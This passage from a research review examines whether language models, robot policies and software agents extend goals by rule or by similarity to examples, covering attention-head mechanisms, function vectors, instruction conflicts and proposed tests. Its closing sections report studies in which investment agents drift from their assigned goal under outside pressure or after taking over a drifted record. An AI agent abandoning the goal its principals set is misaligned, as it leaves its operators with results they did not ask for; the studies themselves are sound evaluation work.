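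The details can also test how the assistant extends the instruction. If it applies the instruction as a rule, it should forward large invoices equally often whatever they look like. If resemblance to the examples interferes, it should forward them least often when they look most like an invoice it handled differently. The test should include new large invoices from W and from a supplier that appears in no example. An assistant that leaves W's in the inbox but forwards all the others has probably combined the instruction and the examples by treating W as an exception.

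To separate the effect of contrary examples from the effect of distance between the instruction and the final invoice, every conversation should have the same length, say 50 turns. The number of contrary examples could be 0, 1, 5 or 25, with the remaining turns about something the instruction doesn't cover, such as calendar entries. The instruction should appear at the start in some conversations and just before the final invoice in others, always in its own message. If contrary examples matter in themselves, forwarding should become rarer as their number rises, even when the instruction comes last. If distance matters in itself, forwarding should be rarer when the instruction comes at the start, even without contrary examples.

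A few controls follow from the earlier results:

- Each action should take each role in some of the trials, in case training has given the model a preference for one of them.
- The assistant should write a short note about each invoice, so that it can't succeed by repeating a fixed phrase.
- In some trials, the owner should say that the contrary examples were a former clerk's mistakes. If the assistant had followed them as evidence of what she wants, it should stop.
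- The experimenter should check that the model can still state the instruction, but in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking a model about its behaviour can change it.

The experimenter should also record the probability of each action, not just which action is most likely, to see whether the assistant's preference shifts gradually or suddenly as contrary examples are added.

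## What happens inside the network

In a behavioural experiment, researchers can only infer a model's method from its answers. If the model's weights are public, they can also examine the calculation and change one step to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work concerns attention heads, because only they carry information from the examples or the instruction to the position where the model produces its answer.

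### Attention as comparison with examples

An attention head can carry out the exemplar calculation from psychology almost exactly. At each position in the text, the head computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. At the current position it also computes a third list, the query, and compares it with each earlier key by taking the dot product q·k, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The head then passes on a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on the positions whose keys best match the query.

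Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, set out the connection for queries and keys of length 1. In that case the match depends only on d, the distance between query and key:

q·k = 1 − d² ÷ 2

Let v be the value at each example and T a constant that sets how strongly the head favours close matches. The head's output is then

Σ exp(q·k ÷ T) v ÷ Σ exp(q·k ÷ T) = Σ exp(−d² ÷ 2T) v ÷ Σ exp(−d² ÷ 2T)

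The sums run over the examples. The two sides are equal because the factor exp(1 ÷ T) appears in every term and cancels. Suppose the value is 1 for an invoice the owner archived and 0 for one she kept. The output is then the summed similarity to the archived invoices divided by the summed similarity to all the example invoices, which is the context model's probability of archiving.

The context model usually uses plain distance where this formula uses squared distance, but this makes no difference for features with only two values. For the owner's three invoices, size and supplier can each be coded as 0.71 or −0.71, so that every key has length 1. The new large invoice from X then has a match of 0 with W's large invoice, 0 with X's small one and −1 with W's small one. If T is 0.62, the head gives the three invoices weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and its output is 0.45. The exemplar model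 gave the same probability when each mismatch multiplied similarity by 0.2.

Ralston and Sloutsky, in *Retrieval of Hierarchically-Organized Concepts in a Recurrent Memory System*, reach the same correspondence from psychology. The sharpness of attention corresponds to the sensitivity parameter c, so a very sharp head uses only the nearest example. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training a single attention unit of this kind amounts to learning how similar an example must be to influence the prediction. If every function in the training data is constant, for instance, the unit does best by averaging all the labels equally. Training can also give some features more weight and others less when it sets the queries and keys, so a head could come to imitate a rule about size.

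Key vectors in real networks vary in length, and longer ones can get extra weight. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that even then, attention can compute a similarity-weighted average exactly, provided the network first expands its inputs to include products of features. These results establish what an attention head could compute, but experiments are needed to show whether trained models do it.

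### Finding a match and copying what followed

An invoice and its label occupy different positions in a prompt. For the calculation to work, the label's position needs a key that describes the invoice, and a head in an earlier layer can supply one by copying information forward. The simplest such circuit contains an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If the prompt contains "Invoice 4471: archive" and later "Invoice 4471:", the circuit predicts "archive". This is the context model with c so high that only an exact match counts. Li Ji-An, Corey Zhou and colleagues (2024) find that induction heads closely resemble an established model of human episodic memory.

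Exact copying doesn't help with an invoice the model has never seen, but partial matches may. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a straight line they fell on. With few examples, the model tended to give a new pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers. It also leaned toward labelling pairs by which of the two numbers was larger, which is closer to using a rule.

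A third method could override both. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation for every pair it was then given, even when the prompt had already shown that pair with the other label and an exact match would have given the right answer.

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal states after learning from context and after fine-tuning on the same examples, which led to similar accuracy. After fine-tuning, the states in the middle layers had collapsed into two opposite clusters, one per label. After learning from context, the states in every layer still reflected the particular numbers. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that small transformers generalized by rule from information stored in their weights and by similarity from information in context, since irrelevant details that a network has discarded can't affect its answers.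 But a network may keep details without using them, and training a model to produce only two labels may cause some collapse however it generalizes.

### Heads that track abstract roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues looked for a more abstract process in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt had two groups of three random tokens in the same pattern, ABA or ABB, then the first two tokens of a third group. After "dog lamp dog" and "blue seven blue", the model should complete "tree sock" with "tree". It got 95% of these problems right. The groups shared no tokens, so the model could not have found the answer from resemblance between the words.

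To find the heads responsible, Yang and colleagues used patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They paired prompts in which the same token ended each group but played a different role, as in "dog lamp dog" and "lamp dog dog". Patching a head that represents only the token should have no effect, because the token is "dog" in both. Patching a head that represents the role should push the model toward the answer the other pattern requires. Together with a second test that varied the answer token, this revealed three stages:

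- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, turn each token into a variable, A or B, according to which other token in its group it matches.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict the next variable from the sequence of variables in the earlier groups.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that the predicted variable stands for in the current group.

When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after they had switched off nearly all of them. Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, scores for the two kinds of induction had a correlation of only 0.13.

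The first stage still depends on similarity. A symbol abstraction head compares the third token of a group with the two before it and attends to the identical one. It then passes on that token's position in the group, mostly without the token itself. So a comparison between query and key can support extension by rule or by similarity, depending on which features are compared and what the values contain. The symbolic induction heads also use the examples, but they compare them by role.

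The variables were not perfectly abstract, because the output of the first two kinds of head retained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it. An assistant with variables like these could mostly follow a rule about size but still be slightly influenced by a familiar letterhead.

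### How examples and training strengthen the circuit

Smaller models have the same three stages. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced them in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B as the number of examples grew. With one ABA example, Gemma was right only 17% of the time, but the circuit was already detectable. With ten, it was right 99% of the time and used largely the same heads, some of which had up to eight times the effect they had with one example.

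Wessel then patched the outputs of these heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, which raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. In prompts with no examples, patching raised it from 1% to 56%. The same two tokens led to either answer, depending on whether the patched outputs came from an ABA or an ABB prompt. For Llama, patching the symbolic induction heads worked about equally well when the two prompts shared no tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, patching lost roughly a third to a half of its effect, so their representation of the rule was partly tied to particular tokens.

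This evidence suggests that the examples strengthen a signal in a circuit that training has already produced, rather than building a rule from nothing. It doesn't show how a model extends a goal for which it has no such circuit.

The training data seems to determine whether the circuit develops. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* tested this in networks trained from scratch. It swapped the internal representation of role A for that of role B and counted how often the answer switched accordingly. The switch rate was near zero after training on 200 different examples and 100% after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the rate was 5% when the training data contained two rules and 95% when it contained ten. Networks trained on data in which particular tokens always filled particular roles answered familiar problems almost perfectly,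 but the swap had almost no effect on their answers. Plain networks without attention showed the same dependence on the training data, so attention isn't essential to the mechanism.

### Rule information spread over the prompt

If a model extracts one rule from its demonstrations, it might store that rule in one place. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed a similar mechanism, in which the model compresses all the examples into a single vector and uses it to answer the query. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no such vector in tasks where one example is not enough to determine the rule. Instead, the model formed a separate rule vector at the position of each example's answer, and all of these vectors contributed to the output.

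This arrangement is partway between applying an abstract rule and relying on similarity to examples. The model combines contributions from separate examples, as an exemplar learner does, but Zheng and colleagues report that each contribution encodes an abstraction of the rule. This arrangement would help explain the demonstration-conflict results, in which one wrong example could lead a model to apply the wrong rule to new numbers.

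Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, question how abstract the stored information is. They gave Llama 3.2 3B five examples of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals, and replaced parts of its internal state with averages from another task. A simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the state at the last example's position, but replacing the state there never made the model switch tasks, in any of the 28 layers. For one pair of tasks, repeating a word and putting it in capitals, replacing the state at all the example answers in layer 8 made the model switch 94% of the time. Replacing it at the example inputs had no effect. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) also locates most of the rule's direct contribution at the labels.

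Most pairs of tasks did not transfer, and the average transfer rate over all 56 pairs was 16.7%. Even the same operation failed to transfer when one version added a full stop to the answer, or wrote "five" where the other wrote "5". Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the form of the output rather than the abstract task. But the full stop may also have changed the number of tokens, so the replaced positions may not have lined up. Sentiment tasks transferred at 95% to 100% when only the label words changed, for example from "positive" to "good", so the templates are somewhat general.

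Reading a task from a model's state is evidently different from finding the information the model uses. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Information that identifies the task is present fairly continuously throughout a prompt, but a representation that can make the model perform the task in another context appears only at certain key tokens. In tasks with several parts, this representation is spread more widely.

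### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, developed a way to find the heads that carry a demonstrated task. They first ran a model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

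CIE = P(y | shuffled prompt, a := ā) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

Here y is the right answer, a is the head's output, and ā is the average of that output over the correct prompts. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 20% after the shuffled examples and 26% once ā replaces a, the head's effect is 6 percentage points.

Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by averaging this effect over tasks and prompts. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they took the top 10 of 448 heads and added up their average outputs for one task to get that task's function vector. When they added this vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, the model performed the task without any examples.

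| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks and include only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J completed a sentence that began 'The word "x", means', it produced the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

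Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors are largely the same as the ones they identified as symbolic induction heads (a correlation of 0.82). Wessel tested this link by adding a function vector for the ABA rule to Gemma prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were turned off. The vector therefore seems to specify the rule, which later parts of the network carry out.

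A function vector that works on new inputs and in new contexts shows that the model's representation of a task can be separated from any one set of examples, as an abstract rule would be. But the method averages over many prompts with different examples, which tends to remove whatever is specific to one prompt. If W's large invoice influenced a decision because it resembled the new invoice, most of that influence would disappear from the average. Function vectors are therefore poorly suited to detecting exemplar-based generalization.

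### Different heads for instructions and demonstrations

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions. They used 50 datasets, nearly all from Todd and colleagues' collection, with tasks such as translating a word, naming a country's capital or choosing the first of five words. A larger model wrote several instructions for each task, and they kept the five that worked best.

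An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so for uninformative prompts they instead used strings of unrelated tokens, extracts from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks, each matched to the real instruction in length and in probability under the model. They then scored the heads as before, averaged the scores over the three kinds of prompt, and built instruction function vectors from the 20 highest-scoring heads. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

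The main comparison was between the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant). Yet the post-trained 8B model had 85% accuracy with either instructions or ten examples. The overlap is still well above chance, because the smaller model has 672 heads and the larger one 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

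The top demonstration heads had two to five times the average effect of the instruction heads. Davidson and colleagues infer that models spread their handling of instructions over more heads than they use for demonstrations.

They also built mixed vectors by choosing heads using one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and recording those heads' outputs under the other. All the mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones. In most cases, instruction heads with outputs from demonstrations lost less accuracy than demonstration heads with outputs from instructions. The heads' causal effects, measured as changes in probability, follow the same order.

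| Model | Demonstration heads, given demonstrations | Instruction heads, given demonstrations | Instruction heads, given instructions | Demonstration heads, given instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

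Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, whereas demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. They take this to suggest that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models. The scores support this asymmetry only in absolute terms. Given demonstrations, the instruction heads have 16% to 25% of the effect of the demonstration heads. Given instructions, the demonstration heads have 28% to 50% of the effect of the instruction heads. In relative terms, then, the demonstration heads are the better substitutes, so the main evidence for the asymmetry is the accuracy of the mixed vectors.

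Adding both function vectors at once worked better than adding either alone, except in the base 8B model. This could mean that they carry different information, but adding two vectors is also a stronger intervention than adding one. As a control, the researchers added the same vector twice, and in some models this worked about as well as adding the two different ones. The advantage of two different vectors was clearer when the researchers chose the best layer for each model, so both explanations are probably partly right.

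Post-training made instruction vectors more effective. In the base models, the heads used only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than the demonstration heads, but after post-training they were at almost the same depth. Instruction vectors from post-trained models also greatly improved some base models, but they had little effect on the base Llama 3.2 models or made them slightly worse. In OLMo 2, the vectors improved after training on sample responses and again after training on people's preferences, but the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Camassa and Shiller saw a similar pattern in how often an OLMo model followed instructions when the examples contradicted them.

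### Conflicting instructions and the point where an instruction acts

Because instructions and demonstrations rely on partly separate attention heads, a conflict between them might look different inside the network from a conflict between two instructions. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) studied conflicts between instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. In some prompts, the system message and the user gave incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In others, both instructions came from the user, who attributed them to people of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern, or a majority and a minority.

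Simple classifiers could predict which demand the model would obey from its internal state just before it answered, and they were already accurate by about the tenth of 32 layers. The directions they relied on for conflicts between system and user were distinct from those for social standing, which were similar to one another. Zeng also measured how the words of each demand affected the first word of the answer. The two demands pushed in opposite directions in 26% of the system and user conflicts, compared with 16% of those between a majority and a minority. But the system's demand prevailed in only 11% of these opposed cases, while the majority's prevailed in 72%. (These are presumably shares of the opposed cases, since 72% is too high to be a share of all prompts.)

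The model thus detects a conflict with the system message more often but resolves it worse. Similarly, the demonstration-conflict study found that the right and wrong rules were both detectable in early layers, with the mistake emerging later. Zeng's attempt to correct the problem was less informative, because adding the difference between the two kinds of conflict to the model's state shortened its answers whether the system or the user had asked for brevity. In one of the two cases, a random vector also shortened them.

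Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, tested whether an instruction changes how a model reads its input or only what it does with that input. They used five tasks that required a yes-or-no judgement. The model's representation of the input contained about the same amount of task information however the prompt was worded, and this amount was only weakly related to the model's answers. The amount of information in the output positions varied much more and was strongly related to the answers. Blocking attention to the instruction from the input changed little, but blocking it from all later positions, including the output, lowered performance. The contrast was greater in larger models and after instruction tuning.

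If this holds for the inbox, "Archive invoices above £1,000" barely changes how the model represents X's invoice. The model still represents the letterhead and layout, and the instruction takes effect when the model chooses what to do. People who know a rule but still make mistakes on familiar-looking animals seem to be in a similar position, since they have both the rule and the resemblance available. But a model can apply a rule late and still apply it perfectly, so this result allows for interference from similarity but doesn't show that it occurs.

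### Why separate heads do not mean separate modes

Davidson and colleagues compared two sources of a goal, instructions and demonstrations, but did not test how the model extends it. In their experiments, "name the capital" and ten pairs of countries and capitals lead to the same answer for Egypt, and either set of heads could arrive at it by rule or by similarity. Their results therefore don't show that instructions engage a rule system and demonstrations a similarity system, much as COVIS assigns the two methods to different brain circuits. Yang and colleagues found abstract processing in prompts that contained only demonstrations, which rules out the simplest version of that division.

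The method has other limits. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have a common representation of the task that function vectors miss. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and nearly all the tasks have one-word answers that the model could give from its training. A goal such as keeping an inbox in order instead requires many decisions, some of which conflict.

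The invoice test could show more directly whether a set of heads applies a rule or responds to resemblance. A researcher would add details that the new invoice shares with X's old one but not with W's, and record the heads' outputs on each prompt without averaging them. The added details would not change the correct rule. If the heads are applying that rule, patching their outputs from a prompt with many shared details into one with few should not change the decision. If they are responding to resemblance, the patch should make the assistant more likely to keep the invoice in the inbox. Researchers could test the instruction heads in the same way by replacing the three demonstrations with the owner's instruction.

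## Robots and software agents pursuing an assigned goal

A robot or software agent takes many steps toward a single goal, and each step changes the situation it faces next. This makes it easier to see which goal the system is pursuing, because it may complete a whole task that nobody asked for. A software agent's context also accumulates a record of its past actions, and the agent may imitate them.

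### Robots that look up a familiar task

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers typically take a model trained on many kinds of robot data and fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. This training builds the examples into the model's weights, and the prompt contains only the goal, whereas in the inbox the owner's three cases were in the prompt.

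Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested two of these models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, on simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. They made some changes that kept the required movement the same, such as rewording the instruction, and others that required a different movement, by swapping the positions of two objects or asking for something new. On the original tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 92% to 99% of runs, depending on the group of tasks, and it did almost as well with reworded instructions. Its success rate fell to 9% to 47% with swapped objects and 11% to 53% with new requests. GR00T-N1.7 almost never succeeded with swapped objects.

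To describe what the models might be doing, Chen and colleagues define two idealized policies. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to in the current scene:

P(action | scene, instruction) = P(action | g(scene, r(instruction)))

Here r picks out what the instruction is about, such as the bowl, and g locates it in the scene. A lookup policy instead finds the nearest instruction from training:

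P(action | scene, instruction) = P(action | k(instruction))

k(instruction) = the trained instruction j with the smallest d(f(instruction), f(j))

The function f turns an instruction into an internal representation, and d measures the distance between two representations. The robot makes the movements it learned for the nearest instruction, regardless of where the objects are now. This is an exemplar model that uses only the closest example and compares only the instructions. The robot gets its goal from an instruction but extends that goal by similarity.

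To find out what π0.5 did when it failed, the researchers ran 381 altered tests and had a person label each run. In 200 runs the robot carried on with the original task, in 59 it did a different task from its training, and in 5 it combined parts of familiar tasks. Together these make up 69% of the runs. In another 27%, the robot did what the altered task required, or nearly did, and in 4% it moved with no coherent aim. The corresponding figures for GR00T-N1.7 were 73%, 14% and 13%.

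The 69% depends on the mix of tests. In 90 of them, familiar behaviour could still be correct, for example because the target had moved only 10 centimetres. Without these, the share following familiar tasks was 87%. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot had followed familiar behaviour.

The robots did respond to the instruction. In one group of tasks that shared a scene, the researchers changed several parts of the instruction at once, and π0.5 did a different trained task in 21 of 30 runs. A robot that ignored language would have kept doing the original task. π0.5 also still used its cameras. When two objects swapped places, it usually went for the object that now stood where the named one used to be. In nine further tests, the researchers also moved that object by 10 centimetres, and the robot followed it every time.

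Returning to a familiar task is the kind of mistake expected from exemplar-based generalization, as the earlier table of predictions shows. But a rule could also explain the results of the tests with swapped objects. Each object was in nearly the same place throughout the training data, so "pick up whatever is in this spot" fitted the demonstrations as well as "pick up the soup". The switches to other trained tasks are better evidence for similarity, though separate rules triggered by particular words could also produce them.

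### Swapping the robot's internal state

In both models, one part of the network reads the images and the instruction, and another part turns the resulting internal state into movements. Chen and colleagues took 45 runs in which π0.5 had done a different trained task and compared its internal state with the states for ten trained instructions in the same scene. The task the robot actually did was the closest match in 34 of the 45 runs, but in only 22 when the comparison used just the words of the instructions.

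The model's choice therefore followed a similarity beyond shared words. This doesn't prove that the model looked up a stored instruction. If a robot's movements depend on this state, the robot will tend to do the task whose state is closest, however the network arrived at it.

A second experiment tested whether the state affects the robot's choice. The researchers kept the scene and instruction the same but replaced the state at every step with one computed from the start of another task. They did this for 50 pairs of tasks, with four runs each. In 109 of the 200 runs, π0.5's arm ended up closer to the other task's object than to its own. This happened in none of the 200 control runs, which kept the original state. For GR00T-N1.7, the figures were 121 runs with the replaced state and none with the original.

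The robots completed the original task in every control run, but in the altered runs they completed neither the original task nor the other one. The new state was fixed at the other task's starting image, so the robot could no longer use that state to follow changes in the scene. The swap shows that the state influences which object the robot moves toward, but not that it contains everything needed to pursue the goal. The effect also varied between pairs, with all four of π0.5's runs redirected in 25 pairs and none in 21. Because the state combines the image with the instruction, the experiment can't attribute the change to the instruction alone.

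### The same instruction in different scenes

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to what imitation training asks for. The training penalizes the squared difference between predicted and demonstrated movements, so the best possible prediction is the average demonstrated movement for a given scene and instruction. If each instruction always comes with nearly the same movement, then, leaving out the noise that the training method adds,

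E[movement | scene, instruction] ≈ E[movement | k(instruction)]

A policy that ignores object positions can then fit the demonstrations about as well as one that uses them. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help. When the researchers increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, success with swapped objects or new requests stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks. This is only a rough test of the prediction about repetition, because the number of training steps stayed the same, so each demonstration was repeated less often in the larger dataset.

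Their remedy is to train on cases where the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. In simulation, they mirrored each scene, had the robot replay the mirrored path, and kept the successful runs. This raised π0.5's average success rate from 36% to 59% with swapped objects and from 21% to 28% with new requests. Training on each demonstration together with its mirrored counterpart accounted for part of the gain with swapped objects, adding 2 to 5 percentage points in three of the four task groups.

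The two scenes also have to look different. In one group of tasks, mirroring the scene from front to back changed the required movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%, presumably because the model couldn't distinguish which movement each scene required.

The researchers then tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. They trained each model on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four. They then tested the models with the objects and the box in positions that appeared in none of the training layouts.

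| Training | Successes in the original layout | Successes in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, with matching demonstrations trained together | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The improvement fits both modes. In all four groups of simulated tasks, however, the layouts with swapped objects were typically further from the added training layouts than from the original ones. In one group, the median distance was 28.7 centimetres to the added layouts and 6.6 to the originals. A learner that compared whole layouts should therefore still have chosen the old movements. The models seem to have learned to use object positions more generally, although some individual objects may have been near positions from the added demonstrations.

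Retraining also helped with new destinations but not with new objects. When the instruction named a new destination, the original model completed the old placement in 29 of 30 runs and the retrained model in only 3. When the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every training instruction in that group had named the same black bowl, so the model could learn the tasks without using the object's name. This fits the exemplar account, but a rule-based learner could show the same pattern if retraining removed only the rules that the new demonstrations contradicted.

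### Robots that get their goal from a demonstration

In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) put the goal in a demonstration instead. Their method, TabAct, uses a model trained to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers. Each moment of a demonstration becomes a row, with the camera images and the arm's position as inputs and the next few movements as outputs. The robot's current situation is a new row with the movements missing, which the model fills in. The model had no training on robot data, and its weights stayed fixed.

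In the main test of goals, simulated robots had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a cabinet or put the bowl on a plate. The starting images were identical for all three tasks, so for most methods only the demonstration identified the goal. Each method had 180 runs. The researchers recorded whether the robot achieved the demonstrated goal or, if not, one of seven other goals that some methods had been trained on.

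| Method | Where the movements come from | Achieved the shown goal | Achieved an old goal instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRT | Training on the old tasks, plus the demonstration | 0.6% | 15% |
| ICLR | Training on the old tasks, plus the demonstration | 0% | 3% |
| ContextFlow | Training on the old tasks, plus the demonstration and a written instruction | 4.4% | 48% |
| VINN | Average of similar moments in the demonstration | 7.2% | 0% |
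| Retrieve and Play | Most similar moment in the demonstration | 48.3% | 0% |
| TabAct | Table model's prediction from the demonstration | 75.6% | 0% |

The first three methods succeeded 86% to 90% of the time when the demonstration showed one of the old tasks, so they could act competently in this scene but seldom took up a new goal. In one run, ICRT was shown a demonstration of putting the bowl on the plate but put the bowl on the stove, which was an old task. ContextFlow pursued a goal stored in its weights in nearly half the runs, even though it also received a written instruction that stated the same new goal as the demonstration.

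The zeros for the last three methods are less impressive because those methods took their movements only from the new demonstration, so they had no old tasks to fall back on.

VINN and Retrieve and Play are exemplar models in almost the psychologists' sense. VINN finds the ten most similar moments in the demonstration and weights each by exp(−d), where d is its distance from the current image. The generalized context model uses the same exponential curve. Retrieve and Play copies the movement from the single most similar moment and achieved the shown goal in nearly half its runs, so a robot can evidently pursue a demonstrated goal without representing it abstractly.

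To test whether TabAct does more than copy the closest moment in the demonstration, Xu and colleagues gave a nearest-neighbour method the same inputs and outputs as the table model. In their main evaluation of the same three goals, the nearest-neighbour method succeeded 34.0% of the time and the table model 75.6%. The rates were closer on a group of tasks that involved putting groceries in a basket, at 65.8% and 70.2%. The table model is clearly better than copying the closest moment, but it might still be using a more flexible kind of similarity. The study has no test in which following a rule inferred from the demonstration would lead to a different goal than relying on similarity to it.

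General-purpose models can also use demonstrations to control robots. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operated real robots. With only an instruction, it failed all three attempts to pick up a towel and all three to pick up a notebook. After seeing a video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts at each. The video showed how to do what the instruction already asked for, so it probably improved the model's ability to do the task, not its choice of goal.

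### Software agents that imitate their own record

A software agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a long task. As it works, its context fills with its own earlier actions, which can serve as demonstrations even though nobody wrote them for that purpose. The scripted contrary turns in the earlier experiments imitated such a record, but a real agent may produce the contrary examples itself.

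Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, and the available stocks made it impossible to do both. News articles and emails from investors then argued for the other goal without ordering the agent to switch goals.

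The main measure of drift was the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. When the goal was stated briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

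Agents did worse when they had to switch goals. In another test, the system prompt gave them the overall goal of minimizing emissions, but a temporary goal of maximizing profits until the fund reached $5 billion. The longer they had pursued profits, the further most of them drifted from the emissions goal afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of investment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

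These agents could have drifted because they imitated their own profitable investments or because the instruction was far back in the context. Arike and colleagues tested the second explanation by replacing the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and barely increased with the message's length. To test the first explanation, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.

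The comparison suggests that imitation matters more than distance, but Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The random strings also contained no goal that the agent could adopt. An agent that copied them could not use its tools and would automatically get the highest drift score. The experiment therefore shows a tendency to continue the form of earlier replies, which could cause goal drift but is distinct from it.

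When the goal was firmly stated and the only pressure came from outside, agents could keep to it by imitating their own actions from the first few rounds. In the other test, imitating earlier actions led them away from the goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without written reasoning. They measured drift in each round as

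drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) ÷ total budget

A score of 0 means the whole budget is in stocks that fit the goal, and 1 means it is all in stocks that don't fit. Under outside pressure alone, every newer model stayed at about 0 for 30 rounds.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted from maximizing profits, the goal still stated in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without written reasoning generally continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. In another test, the models took over after a long phase in which GPT-4o-mini had correctly pursued low emissions before it was supposed to switch to profits. Only GPT-5.1 reliably reached a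 score of 0 within ten rounds.

Some of this drift may come from inheriting a portfolio rather than from imitating the earlier record. In the second experiment, the models usually put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they had taken over, which was enough to raise their drift scores. Results from a simulated emergency room fit this explanation. The agents had to put insured patients first in a queue despite pressure to prioritize by medical need. Most models that took over a drifted queue recovered completely, perhaps because they could correct the order directly. Menon and colleagues suggest that the task was also simpler.

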